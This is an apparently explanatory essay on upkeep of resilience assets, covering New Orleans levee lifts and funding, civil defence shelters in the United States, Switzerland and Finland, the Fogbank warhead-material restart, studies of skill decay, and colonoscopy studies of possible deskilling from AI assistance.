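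Other published dates are much more reassuring. *Shrinking post-Katrina levees need $1B in upgrades* (Frank, 2025) reports that the builders aimed for adequate protection through 2057 and that the Corps's 2021 evaluation puts the shortfall at 2073. The dates probably conflict because they describe different things. Without lifts, the fastest-sinking stretches could fall short decades before the rest, and agencies have already raised some of them. The Corps also used 2073 to decide how high its future lifts should go, so the date doesn't guarantee that every stretch is safe until then.

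The cost estimates have changed almost as much. In December 2019 the Corps proposed spending about $3.2 billion over 50 years, according to The Waterways Journal's *Corps Offers Plan To Raise Nola Levees*. The final plans of August 2021 came to about $1.7 billion ($1.1 billion for the east bank and $602 million for the West Bank), according to the journal's *Corps Releases General Re-evaluation Reports For NOLA-Area Levee Lifts*. The ground can't have changed enough in twenty months to explain the difference, so both figures should be treated as rough. By December 2021 the West Bank estimate had risen to $663 million.

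Spread over fifty years, $1.7 billion is $34 million a year, or about 0.2% of the system's construction cost. Earth and concrete are durable compared with masks, which lose 20% of their value a year if they have a five-year shelf life. The $34 million doesn't cover the pumps, gates or routine inspections.

### Who builds and who maintains

The federal share shrinks as a project ages.

| Work | Federal share | State and local share |
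|---|---|---|
| Studying whether to raise the levees | 100% | 0% |
| Designing and building the lifts | 65% | 35% |
| Operating, maintaining and repairing them afterwards | 0% | 100% |

The commitment in the last row is open-ended. Once the West Bank lifts are complete, the state and its local partners must keep the levees at the authorised height, however far the ground sinks or the sea rises. The Corps's 2021 report allows $417,000 a year for operation and maintenance but does not estimate the cost of this further duty, because future sea level is too uncertain. Louisiana has therefore been planning to accept a permanent duty without knowing what it will cost. The state may also still be paying for the original system, since a 2022 federal law moved the deadline for its last construction payment from 2023 to 2032, according to Dredging Today's *The strongest WRDA for Coastal Louisiana in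 over a decade*.

This division gives both sides a reason to neglect upkeep. The federal builder can save money by choosing a design that needs more maintenance, because the local owner pays for all of it. The local owner, however, pays only 35% of a federal rebuilding project. Suppose a levee board skips $1 million of repairs, and the damage later adds $2.5 million to such a project. The board pays $875,000 of that, so it saves $125,000 while the public as a whole loses $1.5 million. Skipping repairs saves the board money unless the later bill is more than about 2.9 times the cost of the repairs (1 ÷ 0.35).

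The calculation leaves out the risks that a flood comes first and that Congress never funds the rebuilding. Flood insurance gives New Orleans an unusually strong reason to maintain its levees. In Jefferson Parish, next to the city, 74% of homes have federal flood cover, compared with less than 4% nationwide. If a levee there sinks too far, homeowners may lose that cover before any storm arrives. Few other resilience assets carry such a penalty; letting a mask stockpile expire, for example, does not affect anyone's insurance. But the penalty applies only at the 100-year standard, so it gives officials little reason to aim higher.

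### Money and pumps in 2025 and 2026

Work on the lifts has begun slowly. In April 2025, nearly four years after the final plans, the Corps and the local flood authority agreed to spend $4.6 million on designs for the east bank. In May 2026, the Corps, the state and three local bodies signed an agreement to start design for the West Bank, according to the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority's *USACE, CPRA Sign Design Agreement for West Bank and Vicinity* (2026). Design is a small fraction of the cost, and construction is still unfunded. Ryan Foster, the engineering director of the east bank authority, told Frank that work on the system never ends.

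Officials also plan a three-year, $3 million study of what it would take to raise the east bank's protection to withstand a 200-year storm, one with a 0.5% chance of occurring each year. Funding for the works is not guaranteed, according to Asteur en Louisiane's *La Nouvelle-Orléans étudie le renforcement de ses digues face aux risques climatiques* (2026). The higher standard would cut the chance of a storm exceeding the design level within 50 years from 39% to 22%.

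Pumps wear out much faster than levees, so a single depreciation rate for the whole system would be misleading. When a hurricane approaches, operators close gates on three drainage canals to keep the lake out, and 17 large pumps lift the city's rainwater over the barrier. Thirteen of the 17 were due for repair before the 2025 hurricane season. The upkeep was done on time, but only just. All thirteen had passed tests with running water by 30 May, two days before the season began, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2025).

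Those pumps can remove only the rain that the city's own drainage network inside the ring carries to them, and that network is short of money. A household protected from the sea by a multibillion-dollar barrier could therefore still flood in a summer downpour. Tesfaye reported in *New Orleans needs a stormwater fee, but how should it be implemented?* (2026) that officials, experts and advocates agree on the need for a fee but not on how to charge it. Residents may vote on drainage fees in spring 2027, according to WRNO's *New Orleans May Vote On New Drainage Fees Following Recent Floods* (2026).

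### How much upkeep is enough?

The best-known rule of thumb for maintenance budgets comes from the US National Research Council's *Committing to the Cost of Ownership* (1990), which advised owners of public buildings to budget 2 to 4% of replacement value a year for routine maintenance and repair, and more if they had a backlog. The range suits a large collection of buildings of mixed ages. It is a poor guide to a single asset, particularly one that is not a building, such as a levee. For the New Orleans system, 2 to 4% of the construction cost would be roughly $290 million to $580 million a year. An earth bank needs a far smaller percentage, while a pumping station could easily need more.

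Many American infrastructure owners seem to spend too little on maintenance. The American Society of Civil Engineers gave the nation's levees a D+ in its 2025 report card, up from a D in 2021. Civil engineers stand to gain from more construction, so the grade isn't neutral, and it doesn't describe any particular levee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, also reported that federal agencies' backlog of deferred maintenance more than doubled between 2017 and 2024, to about $370 billion. The agencies estimate their own backlogs, so the total is rough.

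Consider an asset that would cost $1 billion to replace and needs 3% a year, or $30 million. Its owner spends 1%, or $10 million, and puts off $20 million of work every year. If neglected defects get no worse, the backlog B simply grows by $20 million a year. If they grow costlier at a rate g, then

B(t+1) = (1 + g)B(t) + $20 million

| Years of underspending | Backlog if defects get no worse ($ million) | Backlog if they worsen 5% a year ($ million) | Backlog if they worsen 10% a year ($ million) |
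|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 111 | 122 |
| 10 | 200 | 252 | 319 |
| 20 | 400 | 661 | over 1,000 |
| 30 | 600 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |

The owner would do better to replace the asset once the backlog passes $1 billion, which happens after 26 years at 5% and after 19 years at 10%. Even in the mildest case, where the backlog is $200 million, clearing it over ten years means spending $50 million a year, five times the old budget, without gaining anything new.

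### Does a deferred dollar cost several later?

Advocates of maintenance often claim that a dollar of deferred repairs costs four dollars or more later, but the claim is incomplete without a time span. A repair's cost has to grow by about 15% a year to quadruple in ten years, or about 7% a year to quadruple in twenty. Some defects worsen that quickly, but many worsen more slowly.

The claim is most convincing where a small defect lets in something more destructive. Water enters a cracked road and weakens the base, so a road that needed only sealant ends up having to be rebuilt. Pavement is the best-supported case, because highway agencies regularly survey their roads' condition and know what each treatment costs. A leaking roof ruins the ceilings and wiring below it. Salt that reaches the steel inside concrete makes the steel rust and swell, which cracks the concrete. For concrete, engineers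 often cite W. R. de Sitter's "law of fives" from the 1980s, by which costs rise fivefold at each stage of neglect. But it is a rule of thumb, and using the same multiple at every stage is a reason to be suspicious of it.

Levee height is different, because a lift done ten years late takes roughly as much earth as the crew would have used over those years anyway. The extra cost falls on whoever floods in the meantime. The Corps expects its West Bank plan to prevent about $5 of damage for every dollar spent. That is weak support for the popular claim, because the figure counts flood losses averaged over fifty years, and a short delay to a levee that still has height to spare would cost almost nothing.

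The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers advertises $114 in prevented damage for every federal dollar spent on the levees of the lower Mississippi and its tributaries. This average combines construction, operation and maintenance, and it excludes local spending from the costs. It shows that the levees were a good investment, but it doesn't measure what one more dollar of maintenance would achieve, and averages of this kind can mislead badly when used for that purpose.

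### When waiting is sensible

Deferring maintenance can also make sense. Ignoring the risk of failure, it saves money in present-value terms whenever the cost of a repair grows more slowly than the owner's discount rate. The West Bank plan already relies on this by scheduling each lift, or raising of the levee, for when the previous one has settled to the required height. The work costs $663 million in total, but the Corps's annual figures imply a present cost of about $507 million at its discount rate of 2.25%. Raising everything at once would cost more, and the weak soil might not bear the weight.

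Owners should also stop maintaining what they are about to replace. A pumping station due for demolition next year does not need repainting. But replacements often arrive late, as they did for the smallpox vaccine, and an owner who has skipped upkeep is then left with a failing asset for years longer than planned. The case for stopping maintenance is therefore much stronger when the replacement has a budget and a contractor than when it has only been studied.

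The study of 200-year protection will take three years, and construction could be decades away. If Congress eventually pays for higher levees, some lifts to today's standard could be partly wasted. Engineers can reasonably postpone a lift where surveys show the levee will stay above its required height until Congress decides. Where a levee is already close to that height, waiting would expose the people behind it to a greater risk of flooding for the sake of a project that may never happen.

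## Civil defence shelters in the United States, Switzerland and Finland

People who look after nuclear shelters get no regular reminder to check them, unlike officials in New Orleans, who have a reason to check their levees and pumps every hurricane season. During the Cold War, the United States, Switzerland and Finland prepared to shelter civilians from a nuclear attack. The US government stopped stocking its shelters after about ten years, while Switzerland and Finland are still building new ones.

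### Crackers in American basements

The US government revived civil defence in 1961, when a crisis over Berlin made nuclear war seem close. Shelters that could withstand an explosion would have cost $200 billion by one estimate, according to History.com's *Nuclear fallout shelters were never going to work*. Officials settled for protection against fallout, the radioactive dust that spreads in the weeks after an attack. A nationwide system of fallout shelters became the programme's main goal, according to the federal audit office's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (GAO, 1971).

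The U.S. government mostly used existing buildings as fallout shelters. Surveyors looked for basements and other spaces that would block enough radiation, and officials marked them with signs and stocked them. The federal government sent two weeks' worth of food, water and other supplies, which local civil defence officials put in place, according to ORAU's *The History of Fallout Shelters in the United States*. Defence officials were still describing this work to the U.S. Senate at a hearing on the 1969 budget.

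Much of the food was crackers made from bulgur wheat. Companies baked more than 20 billion of them before production ended in 1964, according to Sarah Pruitt of History.com. That is about 100 for every American at the time, or seven a day for two weeks. A defence official told Congress in 1962 that bulgur would keep, because some had still been edible after 3,000 years in an Egyptian pyramid. Even if that was true, dry grain keeps far better than baked crackers, whose fat turns rancid.

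There were no new crackers after 1964, so the food in the basements got older. By 1971 the government had decided to phase out stocking, and it later stopped keeping a list of the shelters. Many of the food kits that officials had rushed out in 1962 rotted in warehouses, according to the Kansas Historical Society. Some building owners gave their rations to the charity CARE, which shipped them to Africa and Bangladesh, and a farmer in New York State fed the biscuits to his pigs. The medicines in the shelters aged too, and the federal programme for testing old drugs didn't start until 1986.

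The number of shelter spaces gave little sign of this decline. A basement blocks radiation for as long as the building stands, so the count could stay high even as the food spoiled. In 1977 GAO reported that the existing shelters and the plans for using them needed improvement. Two years later, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that civil defence looked effective on paper, with more than enough identified spaces for the whole population.

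### Build or pay in Switzerland

A Swiss law of 1963 guarantees every resident a shelter place, including foreigners and refugees, according to Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (2024). New large residential buildings, normally those with at least 38 rooms, must include a shelter. Builders of smaller homes pay a "replacement contribution" instead, which the cantons (states) use to build public shelters and renew old ones. The country now has about 370,000 shelters, around 5,000 of them public, with room for more than nine million people, according to de Thier's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* (2026). That is slightly more than one place per resident.

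Some of these shelters are over forty years old. Their ventilation units and gas filters are reaching the end of their lives, according to *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025), a fact sheet from the federal civil protection office (BABS). The parts can't always be replaced. Swissinfo reported on an unpublished federal plan to abolish private shelters with fewer than seven places, because manufacturers no longer make their ventilation units and refitting them would cost more than it was worth. Officials also doubted that civil defence staff could manage so many tiny shelters in an emergency. These are good reasons to doubt the smallest shelters, but hardly the larger ones.

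The government has since chosen a slower course. It plans to replace worn-out small shelters over the medium to long term with public ones, some of them in command posts that civil defence no longer needs. New rules took effect on 1 January 2026:

- Extensions, conversions and changes of use now count as new buildings, so their owners must build a shelter or pay.
- The replacement contribution rises to CHF 1,400 per place, in line with what a shelter currently adds to the cost of a building.
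- Where a municipality has fewer places than residents, the authorities can require shelters in smaller residential buildings too.
- The rules now cover how long components may stay in service and when owners must replace them.
- Public shelters without bunks and dry toilets must get them.

The federal government will also spend about CHF 220 million over 15 years on command posts and other civil defence facilities, but not on residents' shelters. Its yearly budget rises from CHF 9 million to 12 million in 2027, 13 million in 2028 and 15 million from 2029, which adds up to 220 million by 2041. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to modernise shelters amid global conflicts* reports about 200 structures, so each would get roughly CHF 1.1 million.

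The cantons can draw on about CHF 880 million in replacement contributions for residents' shelters, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Council wants to modernize ageing shelters due to wars*. That is about CHF 95 per place, while rebuilding would cost CHF 1,400 per place, or around CHF 13 billion in total. If the cantons spent the fund evenly over 15 years, they would have about CHF 6 per place per year, or less than 0.5% of replacement value. New contributions will add to this, and a bare concrete room needs far less upkeep than an office building. However, BABS foresees that some cantons may run short or may already have spent the money on other things, and those cantons must pay from their ordinary budgets.

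### Owners' duties in Finland

Finland resumed shelter building in 1954. The duty to build them at first covered only likely targets, such as large cities and industrial areas, and was extended to the whole country in 1990, according to Kyrenius (2025), in *Suomalaiset väestönsuojat heijastavat aikansa uhka-arvioita*. Today it applies to buildings above 1,200 square metres, and builders add about 800 shelters a year. Finland has around 50,500 shelters, with places for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Interior minister Mari Rantanen told the Finnish parliament that 85% of the shelters are private.

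The property owner pays to build the shelter and to maintain it for as long as it exists. Kyrenius, an engineer who wrote his doctorate on the system and trains shelter inspectors, considers this the principle that the rest of the system depends on. Making owners pay has also kept the shelters basic. Each person gets 0.75 square metres, less than the area of a camping mat, and in summer the rooms can become dangerously hot for old or sick people.

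He estimates that the whole system cost about €4.4 billion, or around €920 per place. Over fifty years that comes to €18 per place per year, compared with CHF 28 for a new Swiss place at CHF 1,400. The comparison is rough because neither figure includes upkeep and the Finnish total comes from decades of building. But even if upkeep doubled the cost, a place would be cheap compared with most other resilience assets in wealthy countries.

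Finnish owners may use their shelters for almost anything in peacetime if they can make them ready within 72 hours of an order from the authorities. In an apartment block, the board of the housing company (the residents' body that owns the building) is responsible for this, according to Suomi.fi's *Preparedness in housing companies*. The equipment needs inspection and maintenance at least every ten years, according to SFS's *Civil defence shelters must be up to par during crisis*.

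Some of the larger shelters are in daily use. Havtil's *Preparedness in their blood*, from a Norwegian safety authority, describes metro stations, car parks and sports halls that double as shelters. One swimming hall in Helsinki can hold up to 3,800 people once staff have drained the pools. Residents use most shelters in apartment blocks to store their belongings. Heka (2026), a Helsinki housing company, held an exercise in January in which residents and other volunteers prepared one of its shelters for use and stayed in it.

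### Would they be ready in 72 hours?

The most reassuring evidence comes from Finland's Ministry of the Interior (2023), which studied the records of 245 regular inspections. It found that 91% of the shelters met its criteria for protection against conventional weapons and 83% for protection against gas and radiation. The gap makes sense because thick walls stop shell fragments without upkeep, whereas keeping out gas takes working filters and airtight seals.

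Väestönsuojien Rakentamisyhdistys (2023), the shelter builders' association, objected that 245 shelters were too few to judge all 50,500 and that the sample wasn't random. The second objection is stronger. A random sample of 245 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points for the first result and five for the second. But this sample covered only certain types of shelter and left out older ones whose filters are probably worn out. Inspection records also tend to miss the most neglected shelters, because owners who never order an inspection have no record.

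The study's standard for repairs was also lenient. Inspectors treated a fault as minor if someone could fix it within 72 hours using common parts such as seals and nuts. This is reasonable for a single building, but the association notes that Finland has only one or two suppliers of suitable door seals, and after a national alert thousands of housing companies would order them on the same day. The ministry accepted that repairing every shelter at once would be impossible. A shelter rated as ready can therefore be unready in a war, because all the others would need the same parts at the same time.

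The trade association had earlier given a much gloomier estimate. Korhonen (2021), an expert at the association of Finnish municipalities, told a parliamentary committee that the trade association had suggested up to half of all shelters were unusable. A member of parliament later repeated a similar figure. The trade association's members sell shelter equipment and inspections, so they benefit commercially when people worry about the state of shelters, and "unusable" could mean anything from a missing toilet to a cracked wall. The share of shelters that would be ready is probably below the ministry's 91% and well above half, though nobody has surveyed enough of the older shelters to be sure.

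It is easier to show that shelters are neglected than to show how widespread the neglect is. The ministry blamed a lack of knowledge and motivation, and pointed out that the person in charge of a shelter is often an outside property manager with several buildings. In Sisäministeriö's *Lausuntopyyntö Väestönsuojan kunnossapito ja toimintakunnon tarkastus -yleisoppaasta* (2025), a request for comments on a new maintenance guide, the ministry acknowledged that owners and others had not met their legal duties, partly because they had no instructions to follow. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan pelastuslaitos' *Paloturvallisuuden itsearviointi* (2024), a notice from a regional rescue service, lists faults that housing companies must fix, such as shelter air intakes that road crews or builders have covered with asphalt.

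### What kept two of the systems going

Finnish officials, including one from the interior ministry who spoke to AFP, tend to say that shelters stay in good condition because people use them. This is believable for the Helsinki swimming hall, which has had the same head of maintenance for almost thirty years and where swimmers complain at once about a leak or a broken light. But neither swimmers nor people storing bicycles in a shelter ever need the gas filter. Everyday use can even cause damage, and the ministry found faults that came from alterations and careless use.

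American shelters were also in everyday use. The Office of Technology Assessment counted underground car parks and subways among them, and these stayed in good repair because drivers and passengers needed them. The crackers stocked in shelters went bad because nobody needed them in peacetime. Everyday use maintains little beyond what people need in peacetime. Similarly, rotating stock through hospitals works for masks but not for smallpox vaccine, which hospitals don't routinely use.

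Kyrenius's figures for northern Europe and Switzerland suggest that perceived threat explains the pattern across countries poorly, although it looks like an obvious explanation for Finland, which has a long border with Russia. *Finns who survived Soviet bombings are training the next generation* (Burrows, 2026) reports on people who remember the attacks of the Second World War and now help others to prepare.

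| Country | Shelter places (million) | Share of population | New building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.5 | 45% | Stopped in 1998 |
| Sweden | 6.0 | 57% | Stopped in 2002 |
| Finland | 4.8 | 86% | Continues |
| Switzerland | 9.3 | 107% | Continues |

Norway borders Russia, as Finland does, but it stopped building shelters. Switzerland is neutral and has no hostile neighbour, but it kept building them after the Cold War (Schmitz 2026, *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers*). The United States phased out stocking its shelters while the Soviet Union was still aiming missiles at it. A greater threat may even have weakened the American programme, because many people thought a shelter would be useless against an attack with many bombs.

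Threat better explains when governments pay attention to shelters they already have. Finnish research on shelters began to fade in the late 1980s, and in 2018 the authorities still had no exact figures on how many shelters worked, according to a document of the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government counted the shelters and studied their condition. In September 2026 it carried out its first blast tests since 1992, according to the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik's *Finlandia* (2026). That month, more than 2,000 people took part in a drill centred on an underground sports complex in Kuopio, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland holds Europe’s largest civil defence drill since WWII* (2026). The organisers called it Europe's largest civil defence exercise since the Second World War. But the Swiss began planning their repairs in 2020, before the invasion,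 so ageing equipment can prompt action without a new threat.

The strongest evidence favours a standing legal duty paid for by whoever puts up a building. Congress could end the American shelter supplies by not funding them. Finland and Switzerland have no comparable yearly bill for new shelters, because the cost is included in the price of flats and offices. Politicians there would have to change the law to stop new shelters being built. Finland did narrow its duty in 2011, when it exempted buildings under 1,200 square metres, but a programme that continues by default still has a large advantage over one that needs regular renewal.

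The same arrangement works much less well for upkeep. An official can check once, before granting a permit, that a new building has a shelter, but must keep returning for decades to check the filters and seals. The owner gains nothing from these in peacetime, and so has a strong incentive to put off maintaining them. Laws that place safety duties on AI developers could be similarly hard to enforce after a system's launch. Finnish law did not require shelter inspectors to have a particular qualification, though Pelastusopisto, the country's rescue academy, has proposed one. Sweden, which stopped building shelters in 2002, already limits inspection and maintenance to people on an official register, according to the Finnish builders' association.

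Part of the difference comes from what each country invested in rather than from its institutions. Swiss and Finnish owners paid for reinforced rooms, while the US government put much of its effort into food. The Finnish ministry found that shelters generally stay in good condition even after years of neglect and that owners can make them usable again with reasonable effort, whereas rancid crackers have to be replaced. Reinforced rooms have also stayed useful as threats changed. Finnish planners worried about nerve gas in the 1950s and later about days of nuclear fallout, and since 2022 they have prepared for repeated short stays during missile and drone attacks. However, a 72-hour deadline for readying shelters helps only if the order comes well before the first missile.

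Knowledge about the shelters has lasted less well than the shelters themselves. Kyrenius found that Finnish officials of the 1950s and 1960s wrote very detailed technical rules but often did not record the reasons for them. Some reasons were lost when the experts retired, and Kyrenius had to reconstruct them for his doctorate.

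## Lost know-how and fading skills in weapons work, emergency response and medicine

Kyrenius could recover the reasons behind Finland's shelter rules because the rules were written down and the shelters still stood. American weapons engineers had a harder task in 2000, when they needed more of a classified warhead material called Fogbank but no longer had the factory or most of the people who had worked in it.

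Fogbank is a material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, won't say what it is made of. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, a former head of the agency called it an "interstage material", and outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas.

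### Restarting Fogbank

The US government stopped making Fogbank in the early 1990s and dismantled the factory, keeping only a pilot plant for small test batches. In 2000 NNSA began refurbishing the W76 to keep it in service for another 20 to 30 years. The agency had kept few records of how its predecessors made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

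NNSA recognised this as one of the biggest risks to the programme and made a sensible plan, but carried out each part late or incompletely.

- New factory: NNSA wanted it running by March 2005, which would have left two years to relearn the process. It opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. The site had not built a new manufacturing plant for 30 years.
- Pilot plant: engineers experimented there from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the money to other warheads. They started again in 2004 but did less than planned.
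- Substitute material: NNSA dropped the idea in 2000 because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred the original, which had worked in nuclear tests.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. It made Fogbank a priority for all its laboratories and factories, but still delivered the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

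According to a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, cited by TWZ, the cause was a missing impurity. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank came out purer than the old material, without the impurity that the warhead needed. NNSA had to change the new process to make the product equally impure.

Better record-keeping might not have prevented this, because people write down only what they know to be important. The original workers apparently made good Fogbank without knowing everything that made it good. If production had continued, the impurity would have remained without anyone understanding it, at least until a supplier or a safety rule changed.

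GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice for a year. The $92 million total in some accounts counts the $23 million for the substitute twice.

Closing the Fogbank line may have been reasonable in financial terms. It was out of use for roughly twelve years before the planned restart, so keeping it ready would have been cheaper than the $69 million bill only if it cost less than about $6 million a year. This comparison leaves out the cost of the new factory and the trouble the delay caused the Navy, which had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

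NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it called the problems normal for a new production line, though it agreed that retirements had made them worse. The dispute is partly about what "forgot" means. NNSA may well have kept the recipe, but for a time it could not use it to make material that worked. GAO's evidence suggests that lost knowledge was only part of the problem, since the factory's late opening accounts for almost exactly the length of the delay.

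### Can people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the world could, in a limited sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can (definitions quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People pass on tacit knowledge largely by working together.

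MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that during the Second World War, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

If bomb design depends on this kind of skill, it will die out once designers stop working and train no successors. A later government could still build a bomb but would have to reinvent part of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a ban on nuclear tests could start this process even if no country disarmed.

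Fogbank supports their main point, because engineers with some records and a working pilot plant still had to rediscover part of the process. It also shows that a well-funded organisation can recover, since NNSA was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, about a year after it found the bad batches. Better computer models also made up for some of the lost experience. In 2000 they could not show convincingly that a substitute would behave like Fogbank, but by 2007 they had improved enough for NNSA to start developing one.

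The stronger claim, that a whole generation's design skill could disappear, remains untested in the United States. The country stopped nuclear tests in 1992 but kept its weapons laboratories open, so older designers could still train younger ones. Supporters of disarmament would welcome such a loss. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament hard to reverse.

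The same problem could recur with other materials. In March 2020 a GAO official told Congress that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not made at scale since 1993, and cited Fogbank as a warning. After refurbishing an earlier warhead, NNSA had also warned against assuming that it could make something again just because it had done so before.

### How fast unused skills fade

Soldiers and emergency workers train for tasks they may never perform for real. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out that people who run automated systems may also rarely or never need their manual skills. Psychologists have tried to measure how quickly such skills fade.

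The best-known summary is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which combined many earlier experiments on skill loss. They divided the drop in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. In the main results, as quoted by Econlib, the loss was 0.1 standard deviations when people were tested within a day of training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice.

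A later review, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only research relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38. The last column of the table converts each effect size into a ranking, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Result | Loss in standard deviations | Share of newly trained people who would outperform the average person after the gap |
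|---|---|---|
| 1998 review, less than a day | 0.1 | 54% |
| 1998 review, more than a year | 1.4 | 92% |
| 1998 review, tasks that reward speed | 0.32 | 63% |
| 1998 review, tasks that reward accuracy | 1.00 | 84% |
| Workplace review, all gaps | 0.38 | 65% |

An effect size of 1.4 implies that the average person after a year performs worse than about 92% of people did originally. The passage that Econlib quotes instead describes people as performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, which sounds like a loss of just over 8%. The 92% is a ranking and doesn't measure the share of skill that remains. If trainees average 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations lowers the average to 66, a drop of 18%. With a standard deviation of 5, the average falls to 73, a drop of 9%. An effect size therefore can't serve as a yearly depreciation rate without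 the original scores.

The gap between speed and accuracy is a problem for emergency work because people who are out of practice may still act quickly but make mistakes. Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost less skill when the later test resembled their training, which is a reason to practise with the real equipment in the real building.

The evidence is weakest for gaps of several years, which matter most in preparing for rare disasters. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, points out that earlier reviews relied on fairly few studies, most with short gaps. A 1948 experiment that MITRE describes is typical, with tests after one, seven and 28 days. The workplace review found losses between 0.24 and 0.84 for gaps longer than a day, but no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the loss.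 A constant yearly rate is therefore only a rough guide to how skills fade.

### What short refreshers achieve

Resuscitation is one of the easiest emergency skills to study, because a training dummy can record the depth and speed of every chest compression. Trials generally find that hospital staff get noticeably worse at it within three to six months of a course. Certificates commonly last one or two years, so staff can still be certified after their skills have declined. Stockpiled drugs, by contrast, often still work after their printed expiry date.

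In trials, brief practice every month or every few months also tends to work better than a single long course each year. To see why, suppose an unpractised skill halves every six months and each session restores it completely.

| Time between sessions | Average skill over the year | Skill just before the next session |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 54% | 25% |
| Three months | 85% | 71% |
| One month | 94% | 89% |

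Twelve ten-minute sessions take two hours a year, less than many annual courses. Real refreshers won't always restore a skill completely, and a hospital has to put a dummy near the ward so that staff can practise between patients. But moving to practice every three months brings most of the gain and is much easier to organise than monthly practice.

### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at finding growths?

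Those skills faded because people stopped using them. Help from AI might also weaken a skill that people still use every week. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres.

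In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months or so after.

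Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. This was a before-and-after comparison, because the randomised trial the centres were taking part in randomised patients only after the AI arrived. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres filled the free places with people from waiting lists, so the doctors could have been seeing different patients. They could also have been more hurried, because the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come, or how long doctors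 had spent looking.

Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. At one, it dropped 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results with AI make the comparison look even weaker. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they had AI, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. The data fit two explanations. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, AI may have looked better than it was in the earlier trials because it had already made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

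Even if AI did cause the drop, these doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They averaged more than 27 years of experience and still did about half of their examinations without AI. More likely, they paid less attention when the software was off. In an earlier experiment, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. Lapses of attention might be quicker to reverse than forgotten skills, but they could do just as much harm when the software fails.

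Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and two of his co-authors later described their work, fairly, as hypothesis-generating.

### What later studies found

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and counted the patients with at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel) of 5 mm or more.

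| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI. Their later rate of 36.3% is weak evidence of a lasting gain, because three doctors with fairly low rates did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's average. The gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Judging by this study, a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely among such doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

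The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The studies also counted different things. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Any loss may have been mostly of smaller growths, which the Norwegian measure partly leaves out. Advanced adenomas are rare, though, so the Polish study could easily have missed a modest change.

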